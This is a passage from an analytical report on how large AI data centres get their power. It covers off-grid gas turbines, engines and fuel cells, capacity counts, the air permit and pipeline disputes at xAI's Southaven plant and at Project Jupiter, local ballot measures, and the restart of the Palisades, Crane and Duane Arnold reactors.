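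Fuel cells also respond slowly to a sudden rise in load, so Bloom adds supercapacitors, which release stored energy quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the 2.45 GW fuel cell plant planned for Stargate New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, and the largest precedent is 58 MW. Bloom says its fuel cells need no additional equipment to handle changing loads, presumably because it counts the supercapacitors as part of the product.

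Gas turbines also have trouble at low output. Modern combustors burn cleanly only above about half of full load, or 35% with upgrades, and emissions rise sharply below that level. If a training run crashed and the load shared by the seven aeroderivative turbines fell from 200 MW to 90 MW, each turbine would drop to 43% of its capacity. The operator could shut two down and run the other five at 60%, but would then need 5 to 10 minutes to bring the two back when training resumed. A large battery could supply the missing power during those minutes.

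A plant with hundreds of engines needs constant maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that 500 engines, each needing minor service every 2,000 hours, require more than 2,000 visits a year, or about 40 a week. At 8,000 hours a year, a Caterpillar engine is due for work on its upper parts after roughly two and a half years and for a full overhaul after ten years. A Jenbacher engine can need major work after seven and a half years.

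### Accepting more interruptions

The American grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, so a typical customer loses around six hours a year. An off-grid campus that aims for 99% would lose about 88 hours. If a year's delay costs $11 billion per gigawatt, the extra 82 hours without power would cost roughly $100 million per gigawatt, about 1% as much. Training tolerates interruptions better than most work because operators regularly save the state of a run and restart from the last copy, which they have to do anyway because chips in large clusters fail often.

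Some owners are choosing lower reliability even with a grid connection. For Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft picked a location with strong utility power and left out on-site generation and the usual battery protection for its AI chips.

Sites that generate their own power have had mixed reliability. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small site in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as a backup. They report 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 40 hours of downtime. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) reports that the turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia stopped for 24 hours in July 2026, and the site ran on diesel generators. It also mentions reports that Abilene went down for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, calls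 off-grid power "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and expects that much of the planned capacity will never be built.

Shah may well be right about the planned capacity, but the sites could still be worth building despite a few bad days. A campus that opened two years early and then lost a week every year would still gain far more operating time than it lost. Lenders might see it differently, because power contracts usually guarantee a certain availability and nobody has yet run a gigawatt campus on engines for long enough to show what level can safely be guaranteed.

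### Switchgear, transformers and electricians

Besides generators, a power plant needs switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect each unit to the site and cut it off in a fault, and transformers, which raise or lower the voltage. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming a bigger obstacle than the generators themselves. Much of it is the same medium-voltage equipment that the data centre needs for its own buildings, so the campus and its power plant compete for the same supply. Utilities need transformers and breakers too, so a campus that goes off-grid avoids the wait for a grid connection but still faces some of the same shortages.

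Labour is similar. An engine plant needs electricians and millwrights, though not the boilermakers who are scarce for combined-cycle plants. SemiAnalysis, the firm where Holbrook and colleagues work, expects American data centre construction to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Electricians account for about 30% of the hours on a site, and their share should reach nearly 40% by 2030. If the power plant takes electricians away from the server halls, the campus may not open any sooner.

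Builders can move some of this work into factories. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that prefabricated mechanical and electrical sections cut licensed electricians' hours on site by about 85%. Fuel cells also need few specialists, which helps explain why buyers will pay twice the price. But nobody has built a site with gigawatts of fuel cells, which would need hundreds of banks working together.

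### How much on-site power is really coming

Published totals for on-site power range from 2 GW to 189 GW, mainly because they cover projects at different stages. A developer can announce a plant with a press release, but ordering equipment takes a large deposit, and construction usually requires a tenant and financing. Capacity counts as operating only when it can supply the data centre.

| Count | Area | Planned or ordered | Under construction | Operating |
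|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | World | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Cleanview, June 2026 | US | About 90 GW | About 1.1 GW | About 2 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, mid-2026 | US | 189 GW | – | – |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | Not stated | 75 GW of firm orders | – | About 3 GW of IT power |
| Cleanview, October 2026 | US | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's figures for the whole world, but almost 90% of the projects are American. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks fossil fuel projects, found that the planned total doubled in six months. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) quotes Jenny Martos, who wrote the nonprofit's report, as saying it is "nearly impossible" to tell the fanciful proposals from the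 real ones. The firm Occam Edge counts only sites where on-site power is the main supply and finds 12, totaling 10.6 GW.

A few very large projects account for much of the planned capacity. *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Amazon has a permit for a 7.65 GW plant at GW Ranch in West Texas. That is more than all the on-site capacity operating in the country. The plant would use 35 turbines averaging nearly 220 MW each, and turbines that large have the longest waits. Fermi America describes its Project Matador, also in Texas, as under construction. But Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found in June that Fermi had no tenant and so could not raise the money, and that satellite images had shown no noticeable work for months as a result.

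Cleanview's October figure of 15.8 GW under construction needs some care. It appears in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), but it is far higher than Cleanview's own announcement that month implies. That announcement, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026), reported that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June and operating capacity had nearly doubled. In June, Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* put 1.2% of 90 GW under construction and 2.2% in operation, which would mean about 4.3 GW under construction and about 4 GW in operation by October.

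The 15.8 GW probably counts the full size of every plant where work has begun, while the smaller figure counts only the units that crews are installing. In late November, Cleanview's website listed 4.3 GW under construction from the five largest makers, including 1.1 GW of Jenbacher engines. Shackelford alone has a permit for 2.6 GW of Jenbacher engines, so that list cannot include the whole plant, but a count by plant would. About 4 GW of machines are being installed now, and the plants they belong to would reach about 16 GW if developers finished them.

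The estimates of operating capacity are easier to reconcile, because Holbrook and colleagues measure IT power and Cleanview measures generators. If every site had the same ratio as Shackelford, with 2.3 GW of generators for 1.4 GW of IT power, then 3 GW of IT power would need 4.9 GW of generators, which matches Cleanview's figure. The match is partly luck, since Holbrook and colleagues give 3 GW both as the capacity already running and as a forecast for the end of the year.

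SemiAnalysis's figure of 75 GW of firm orders is the hardest number to judge. It excludes press releases, so it should be better evidence than the planned totals. It includes about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But it is more than three times what Cleanview counts as operating or under construction, even when Cleanview's figure counts whole plants. SemiAnalysis does not publish the list of orders behind its figure, and it sells data to the industry, including to companies that profit when on-site power looks certain. Cleanview also sells data, but it works from permits and satellite images that others can look up. Some of the ordered turbines belong to speculators who have no site for them.

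Independent forecasts are lower. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, expects only about a quarter of the power planned for giant data centres to go into use (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). The forecast covers data centres in general, but a quarter of Cleanview's 115 GW would be about 29 GW. DiChristopher and Staines (2026), of S&P Global, report that sites with their own plants are expected to serve 22 to 32 GW by 2030.

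Recent growth has been faster than Cleanview expected. In June it forecast 2.8 to 3.2 GW operating by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. Operating capacity had already reached at least 4 GW by October, so the low forecast for 2027 would be right only if construction almost stopped. Construction could stop at individual sites even after the engines arrive, because each plant also needs an air permit and a gas pipeline large enough to run it.

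## Air permits and gas pipelines: the Southaven and Project Jupiter plants

Truck-mounted turbines can be in place within weeks, but the owner still needs permission to run them and enough gas. Utilities handle both for campuses on the grid, while a company with its own plant has to secure them itself. Two of the largest projects took opposite approaches. xAI, now SpaceXAI, started turbines for Colossus 2 before it had a full permit and has had to defend them in court. The developers of Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI campus that Epoch AI lists as Stargate New Mexico, applied for permits first, and in November 2026 they had no power for their finished buildings.

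### Potential to emit and the permit tiers

Burning gas in air produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. For most gas plants, nitrogen oxide emissions determine which permit the owner needs. Under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, regulators look at a plant's potential to emit, which is the amount it would release running at full output for all 8,760 hours of the year. They count turbines used as bridge power the same way, unless the company accepts a binding limit on their hours.

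States issue most of the permits under rules that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves. The limits are in US tons (907 kilograms each).

| Permit | Who needs it | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Minor construction permit | Plants below the major limits | Often a few months |
| Major construction permit, clean areas | Plants at 250 tons a year or more of one pollutant, or 100 tons in certain listed industries | Usually a year or more |
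| Major construction permit, polluted areas | Plants at 100 tons a year, falling to 50, 25 or 10 tons where smog is worst | Usually longer still |
| Operating permit | Plants at 100 tons a year or more | Little, because the owner can usually apply after starting up |

The listed industries include power plants that make steam, so a combined-cycle plant is subject to the 100-ton limit. Piston engines, fuel cells and turbines without steam equipment normally get the 250-ton limit, which gives a company in a hurry another reason to prefer them.

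An applicant for a major permit has to fit the best available pollution controls, model how the exhaust will spread and answer comments from the public. Preparing the application can take months, and the regulator has a year to decide once it is complete. In a polluted area, the applicant must also match the lowest emission rate that any similar plant has achieved, and pay other polluters to cut their emissions by more than the new plant adds. Construction of the power plant can't start until the permit is issued, but work on the server halls may not have to wait, so a campus can end up with finished halls that it can't power.

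Consider a 250 MW plant that emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides for each kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 2.19 billion kWh

2.19 billion kWh × 0.10 g = 219 million g, or 241 US tons

The plant is just under the 250-ton limit. A gigawatt plant with the same equipment would emit 966 tons, almost four times the limit.

Better equipment can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust. In selective catalytic reduction, the operator mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The permit for xAI's first Memphis plant, which uses this method, allows 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 247 MW of turbines, or about 0.036 grams per kilowatt-hour. The table applies that rate to larger plants.

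| Size of the plant | Tons a year at 0.10 g/kWh | Tons a year at the Memphis rate | Rate needed to stay under 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 241 | About 90 | 0.10 g/kWh |
| 1,000 MW | 966 | About 350 | 0.026 g/kWh |
| 1,200 MW (Southaven) | 1,159 | About 420 | 0.022 g/kWh |
| 2,450 MW (Project Jupiter) | 2,366 | About 860 | 0.011 g/kWh |

Even at the Memphis rate, a turbine plant reaches 250 tons at about 710 MW. A larger plant needs a major permit unless its owner brings the total down. The owner can promise to run the plant for fewer hours, but a campus that depends on it can't give up many. The owner can also split the plant in two and apply for each half separately, but this invites a dispute, because regulators are supposed to count the two together if they are next to each other, belong to the same industry and have the same owner or operator. Or the owner can choose equipment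 that produces almost no nitrogen oxides, which in practice means fuel cells.

Toxic pollutants have lower limits of 10 tons a year for any one pollutant and 25 tons for all of them together. The important one for gas turbines and engines is formaldehyde, which forms when gas burns incompletely and can cause cancer. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2014, greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source, so a plant can release millions of tons of carbon dioxide and still qualify for a minor permit.

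### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI put the first Colossus into a former factory in Memphis in the middle of 2024. The local utility couldn't supply the whole site at once, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. At first the county health department treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit if it stayed in one place for less than 364 days. By the spring of 2025, opponents had counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs.

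The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a refinery, a steel mill and a large gas power station nearby. Residents argued that a plant of this size would have needed a permit anywhere else, and that nobody had consulted them. xAI replied that the turbines were temporary and that the permanent ones would have catalysts.

In July 2025, after xAI had run turbines for about a year without a permit, the county gave it one for 15 turbines. Besides the 87 tons of nitrogen oxides, the permit allows about 9.8 tons of formaldehyde, just below the 10-ton limit. This kept the plant out of the major-source category, which was possible because the permanent plant was only 247 MW. Colossus 2 would need several times as much power.

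### Across the state line to Southaven

For Colossus 2, xAI kept the server halls in Memphis and put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old power station. Mississippi exempted "temporary" units from permits for up to 12 months, and its regulator treated turbines on trailers as temporary, so xAI could generate power while it applied for a permit for a permanent plant. The first turbines were on the site by September 2025.

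In January 2026, the EPA issued a new rule for gas turbines. It created a category, with its own pollution limits, for turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. This was a concession to companies that wanted power quickly, but the rule also treated these turbines as stationary sources of pollution, which weakened the argument that a turbine on a trailer is a vehicle or portable engine.

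In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, totalling 1.2 GW. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, then sued under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court. According to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*, the NAACP alleges that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines to power Colossus 2. The permit for the permanent plant doesn't settle whether the earlier turbines were legal.

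xAI's defence rests largely on the state's exemption. It argued that the turbines were mobile sources, that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and that Congress could not constitutionally hand private groups the job of enforcing the law. The federal government took the company's side. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking the court to declare that it does have that power (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). xAI has also told a federal appeals court that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

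On 30 October, Brown refused to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan, the state rules that the EPA has approved. She also held that the plaintiffs may sue and that the law allowing such suits is constitutional. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but her ruling on mobile sources removes much of xAI's best defence.

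The environmental law group Earthjustice calls such suits a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). They matter for plants like Southaven, where no public authority was likely to challenge the turbines because the state had allowed them and the Justice Department wanted the case closed. Neighbours have separately proposed a class action against xAI and SpaceX over noise, arguing that the plant lowers the value of their homes (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

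### How much the Southaven plant may emit

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the allegations include emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. That would be about 20 times the limit for nitrogen oxides in an area with clean air and almost five times the limit for formaldehyde.

The larger figure, 5,000 tons, looks like potential to emit rather than a measurement. Turbines totaling 1.2 GW would produce that much if they ran at full output all year and emitted about 0.43 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is roughly what a modern gas turbine emits without a catalyst and about twelve times the rate in the Memphis permit. With catalysts as good as those in Memphis, they would produce about 420 tons. So the dispute over pollution is largely about how many of the turbines ran without catalysts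 and for how long. Actual emissions were probably lower than 5,000 tons, since the turbines arrived in stages and didn't all run at full output.

The number of turbines running in December 2026 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of about 900 MW of turbine capacity at Colossus 2 is equivalent to 31 turbines of 29 MW, the average size in the Southaven permit. Rented turbines come in several sizes, so the real number could differ considerably.

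The permit is now too small for the campus. With 1,246 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 needs about 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power at its peak. Even with all 41 permitted turbines running and none in reserve, it would be at least 300 MW short. SpaceXAI has to get the rest from the grid or from more turbines. The finished campus, with 1,531 MW of IT power, would need another 300 to 400 MW.

### How much time xAI saved

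xAI had turbines in Southaven about six months before the permit arrived, and nine months after that first September the campus could draw 1 GW of facility power. If the company had waited for the permit in March 2026 and then installed turbines at the same pace, it would have reached 1 GW around December instead of June. The exemption therefore saved about half a year. The true saving could be smaller, because xAI might have applied sooner if it had needed the permit to start, or larger if the permit had run into the sort of trouble that Project Jupiter has had.

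Colossus 2 reached 1 GW in under 16 months, while a large grid connection takes two and a half to three years when all goes well. On that comparison, on-site power saved 14 to 20 months. About a third of the saving came from running before the permit was issued, and the rest came from avoiding the grid.

Half a year is still worth a great deal. At the $11 billion a year that a gigawatt of AI computing can earn in rent, moving the whole schedule back by six months would cost $5.5 billion per gigawatt. The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of 30 turbines as a separate violation for 180 days, the maximum would be:

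30 × 180 × $124,000 = $670 million

The maximum fine is about an eighth of the rent, and courts rarely impose it. A company that can afford the fine would find it worth paying. An order to switch the turbines off would cost far more, but a judge is less likely to issue one once the state has approved a permanent version of the plant.

The next company will find this route harder, because it would have to persuade a court that a temporary turbine is exempt despite Brown's ruling and the EPA's rule. Her ruling doesn't bind judges in other districts, though, and a state that wants a campus can still speed up an ordinary permit.

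### Project Jupiter's first application

Project Jupiter covers about 1,400 acres near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, close to Texas and Mexico. In 2025, Doña Ana County officials backed $165 billion of bonds for the campus. In November 2025, the developers applied for state permits for two gas plants. Each plant would have emitted just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so each could qualify as a minor source.

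The margin was very thin. If the two plants together had the 2.45 GW that the campus now plans, they could have emitted an average of only about 0.021 grams per kilowatt-hour to stay under 500 tons. The Memphis turbines may emit 70% more than that per kilowatt-hour. Opponents could also ask why two plants serving one campus should count separately.

Greenhouse gases drew more attention than nitrogen oxides, even though they didn't affect the type of permit. According to the applications, the plants could emit as much greenhouse gas as New Mexico's two largest cities combined. Oracle replied in an early letter to the state that emissions would rise gradually, because the last building would open 18 months after the first, and that the finished campus would emit less than the figures in the applications. Both points may be true, but those figures are for potential to emit, which is a worst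 case by design.

The state received 7,155 comments, according to News From The States, and the Environment Department decided a public hearing was needed. It postponed its decision on the turbine applications from 22 April to 21 July 2026. The developers then withdrew the applications and redesigned the plant around fuel cells.

### The redesign and the state Supreme Court

The new application, from Yucca Growth Infrastructure, replaces the turbines and the diesel backup generators with fuel cells from Bloom Energy. With fuel cells, a 2.45 GW plant can plausibly stay below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides. Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), dated 2 July, urged the state to approve the application.

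Fuel cells did less to reduce greenhouse gases. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) gives the projected total as 10.1 million tons a year, twice what Albuquerque emits. If the plant runs at 2.45 GW all year, that is 0.47 tons per megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.50 for a piston engine plant that is 40% efficient. New fuel cells should emit less, but the application probably assumes worn cells and constant full output, as permit applications normally do.

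Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that state staff noticed that some of the modelled concentrations of other pollutants had doubled in the latest version. This matters even for a minor source, because a plant can be well below its limit in tons and still fail if too much of its exhaust collects in one place.

The state first set the hearing for 19 October, then brought it forward to 14 September. At a scheduling meeting, a lawyer for Yucca said her client would lose $325 million a month from November if it had to wait (News From The States). That would be $3.9 billion a year, or about $2.2 billion for each gigawatt of the campus's planned 1,750 MW of IT power. The loss would be much less than the $11 billion per gigawatt that the finished computers could earn in a year, perhaps because few of the buildings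 would have been ready.

On 23 August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the hearing, in a decision that Rep. Stansbury's office (2026) describes as unanimous. The court refused the developers' request to let part of the case resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). A long halt could also have delayed the pipeline that was to supply the plant, because the original pipeline plan depended on the state approving the air permits.

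The court lifted its stay on 17 September, again unanimously, and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The state set a new hearing for 7 December, two weeks after its legal deadline of 23 November to decide on the permit.

The developer solved that problem by waiving the deadline. *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* (Willis, 2026) reports that Yucca had revised its application again and, in early November, joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing. The state therefore did not have to decide on 23 November, and the new hearing date depends on when it finishes its work on the revised application. This was the first time the developers had asked for a delay, according to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026).

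The request is odd for a company that expected to lose $325 million a month. One explanation is that a permit based on an outdated application would be easy to overturn in court. Another is that an earlier permit would have been of limited use, because there was no gas to run the plant. Gentin (2026) visited the site and reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that construction of the power plant had not begun by mid-October.

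### The Green Chile pipeline

The plant's gas is supposed to come through Green Chile, a branch pipeline just under 18 miles long that Energy Transfer plans to build for about $60 million. The pipeline is a tiny expense for a campus worth up to $165 billion, but the campus can't run without it.

Part of the pipeline's route crosses state trust land, which New Mexico manages to raise money for schools and other public institutions. The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026 and again in July, when Energy Transfer asked her to reconsider (Schulz (2026), in *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). By August, the pipeline's expected opening had slipped from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027 (Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

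Even February is doubtful, because the pipeline also needs approval from FERC, the federal energy regulator, and in October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged FERC's environmental review (Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). FERC's approval could matter more than the land commissioner's refusal, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a company with a federal certificate for a pipeline can take land from a state in return for compensation. If FERC approves Green Chile, Energy Transfer may be able to take state land in New Mexico this way, though probably only after another lawsuit.

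Oracle has considered bringing the gas by truck. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) reports that compressed gas delivered by truck costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, and that Oracle has supplied a data centre outside Salt Lake City this way for more than a year.

The company could afford trucked gas, but trucks could not deliver enough to run the whole campus. If pipeline gas costs $3 per million British thermal units (Btu), trucked gas costs $12. At the efficiency of Bloom's fuel cells, the difference adds about half a billion dollars a year for each gigawatt generated, which is small compared with $11 billion in rent. At full output the plant would use between 350,000 and 410,000 million Btu a day. A large trailer carries roughly 400 to 600 million Btu, so the campus would need between 600 and 1,000 deliveries a day,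 or one every minute and a half to two and a half minutes. The first 100 MW, enough to start up part of a building, would need only 25 to 40 deliveries a day, which is feasible.

In July, SemiAnalysis already expected the gas shortage to delay the site by one or two years, according to *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Nothing since then suggests that this forecast was too pessimistic. The hearing has no date, the state will need time to decide after it, and Yucca still has to build the plant. Even if all of this goes smoothly, the first substantial power seems unlikely before the middle of 2027, and Epoch AI's date of late 2028 for the full campus looks optimistic.

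### Firm gas contracts and pipelines in Texas

An off-grid campus needs a firm gas contract as well as a nearby pipeline. A firm contract reserves part of the pipeline's capacity, and the customer pays for it every month whether or not it uses the gas. An interruptible contract costs less, but the customer gets gas only when there is room and loses it first in cold weather, when households need heating. Interruptible service is sometimes enough for an ordinary gas plant that runs a few hundred hours a year, but an off-grid campus runs its computers all year and has no other source of power.

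Firm capacity on existing pipelines is often sold out. The pipeline company then has to build more, which it normally does only after customers have signed contracts for 10 to 20 years, as Entergy did for Hyperion's plants. A company that plans to use its own plant as bridge power for three years may therefore have to pay for 15 years of pipeline capacity, though its AI revenues may be high enough to make this acceptable.

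A firm pipeline contract also covers only transport, so a plant can still run short if producers can't supply the gas. In the winter storm of February 2021, wells and processing plants in Texas froze, and many power plants ran short of gas. A campus can protect itself by buying from several producers and storing fuel on site, but few could store enough to generate a gigawatt for more than a short time.

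How long a pipeline takes to build depends heavily on where it runs. A pipeline that carries gas between states needs a certificate from FERC, which reviews whether the pipeline is needed and what harm it might do. This process often takes a year and a half or more before construction starts. A pipeline that stays inside Texas and connects only to others in the state generally avoids it. The owner needs a permit from the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, but does not have to show that the pipeline is needed.

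Land for pipelines is also easier to get in Texas, where about 95% of land is private and pipeline companies that serve the public can force a sale if an owner refuses. In New Mexico, the federal government owns about a third of the land and the state trust owns more than a tenth, so even a short pipeline can need approval from an official who may refuse. West Texas also has more gas than its pipelines can carry away, and producers there have at times paid buyers to take it. A campus built next to the gas field needs only a short branch pipeline and may get its fuel cheaply.

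Texas has also issued air permits for very large plants, including 2.6 GW of engines at Shackelford and 7.65 GW of turbines at GW Ranch. Project Jupiter is a short drive from the Texas border. If its developers had chosen land on the Texas side, they would have avoided New Mexico's land commissioner and courts, and perhaps FERC. They would still have needed an air permit, and El Paso also has a smog problem.

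### Local votes

Opposition has spread beyond these two sites. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures restrict construction in different ways, and opponents most often mentioned electricity bills, water and air pollution. Some counties have also adopted moratoria, which stop new approvals for a fixed period, often six months or a year, while officials write permanent rules.

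A local ban can stop a particular campus, but it does much less to stop a company that has not yet bought its land, because the company needs only one willing county out of more than 3,000. Texas counties generally have no zoning powers outside city limits, so they would struggle to impose such a ban even if their voters wanted one. As with grid connections, the companies that build the largest campuses are the most able to go elsewhere, so local votes will probably affect smaller data centres near cities more than the largest campuses.

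Opposition costs developers more once construction has started. xAI could move its power plant across the state line because it needed only a new site for turbines. Project Jupiter's developers can't move the buildings they have already put up in New Mexico. The county wanted the project, and most of the developers' trouble came from state officials and courts. This gives other developers reason to check the state land office's position and the pipeline routes before starting work, as well as whether the county commissioners support the project.

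Project Jupiter's delay also has little effect on the size of the largest site. Its 1,750 MW of IT power would put it behind Fairwater Wisconsin, Hyperion and New Carlisle even if it opened on time. To slow growth in the size of the largest site, opponents would have to delay all of the leading sites, which are in different states and use different power sources.

Local votes could make the largest sites larger by making new land harder to get. A company that already has a campus, a substation and county support would then have more reason to expand there than to start elsewhere. A state that has accepted one large campus can also become the easiest place to build more. Louisiana, for example, approved three gas plants for Hyperion, and Entergy and Meta now plan seven more.

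## Restarted reactors, existing nuclear plants and small reactors

A reactor needs no gas pipeline and emits almost no nitrogen oxides, so it avoids both problems that have held up Project Jupiter. AI companies have signed contracts for power from closed reactors that their owners are reopening, from operating plants, and from small reactors not yet built.

### What a restart involves

When an American owner closes a reactor for good, it certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it has stopped operating the reactor and removed the fuel. The licence then covers only storage and dismantling. There is no standard procedure for reversing this, so an owner that wants to restart the reactor has to request an exemption and licence amendments. *Reactor Restart Process Overview*, a presentation by NRC staff members Nguyen and Poole, describes a fairly conservative approach in which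 the plant returns to the last version of its operating documents, with few changes, and inspectors check that the equipment and staff still match them.

The exemption for the Palisades plant in Michigan took 22 months, from September 2023 to July 2025, and the repairs took longer. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* lists work on the steam generators, where hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The owner needed permission to line damaged tubes with metal sleeves, and then to repair the reactor's lid and several welds in the cooling system.

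The owner also has to buy fuel and rehire and retrain operators. In Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compares restarting a plant to restarting a car that has sat idle for years, and he thinks the job is relatively straightforward. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that these plants were designed for the storms and floods of fifty years ago and that the owners aren't spending enough to make them safe.

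A restarted plant also needs the right to send its full output into the grid, and other plants may have taken up the transmission capacity since it closed.

### Palisades, Crane and Duane Arnold

No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it. Three American plants are trying.

| Plant | Output | Closed | Early restart target | Target now | Buyer | Status in December 2026 |
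|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | Late 2025 | None from the owner | Two rural electricity cooperatives | Fuel loaded, reactor cold |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | 2028 | 2027 | Microsoft | Under repair, licence requests before the NRC |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | 2028 | Early 2029 | Google, most of the output | Inspections and engineering, federal approvals pending |

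Palisades is the furthest along and about a year late. Holtec International, which had bought the plant to dismantle it, planned to restart it in the fourth quarter of 2025. But the NRC didn't approve the main repair to the reactor's lid until April 2026, about five months later than it first estimated. Holtec had also asked in February for permission to make two more repairs. In July, more than 5,000 tasks remained, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026).

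Holtec began loading fuel at Palisades at the end of August, and on 30 August one of the fuel assemblies tipped over inside the reactor. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. Loading a core normally takes a week or two, so the accident probably caused a delay of about two months. In September, Holtec had no new date for the restart (Arney (2026), in *Refueling paused at Palisades nuclear power plant*). In late October the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, hoped for a restart at the end of November and predicted one by the end of the year (Arney (2026), in *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*).

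The first of those dates has passed. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (30 November 2026) reports that all 204 fuel assemblies are in place and the lid is on. The crew still has to test the safety systems, bring the reactor to its working temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in steps. A first connection in December is possible, but only if there isn't another unexpected problem.

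Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Its owner, Constellation, announced in 2024 that the reactor would restart in 2028, and later brought the date forward. In September 2026 Constellation said it was still ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026)), and federal regulators expected the reactor to produce power by the middle of 2027 (The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026)).

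PJM agreed to reconnect Crane in 2027 but found that the upgrades needed to deliver all of its power might not be finished until after 2030. Constellation therefore sought to use the grid rights of two 380 MW units it owns at Eddystone, near Philadelphia. Those units were due to close in 2025 but have kept running under federal emergency orders, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In June, FERC let the company transfer their 760 MW of rights to Crane. FERC found only that this could "potentially" allow full operation before the end of 2030, so Crane might start in 2027 but still have to limit its output.

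Duane Arnold still needs the most work. A windstorm wrecked its cooling towers in August 2020, two months before it was due to close, and the owner, NextEra Energy, has to rebuild them. Nguyen and Poole's presentation appears to give 2028 for the restart. NextEra now aims for early 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). Iowa's regulators approved the project in June 2026, and in September the federal government finalized a loan of up to $1.9 billion. If Duane Arnold is delayed as long as Palisades has been, it will restart in 2030.

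All three plants also depend on licence renewals. Palisades is licensed only until 2031, and the other two until 2034. Google's 25-year contract with Duane Arnold would run to about 2054, so the NRC would have to extend that plant's licence by two decades.

### Three reactors and one campus

Together the plants would produce:

805 + 835 + 615 = 2,255 MW

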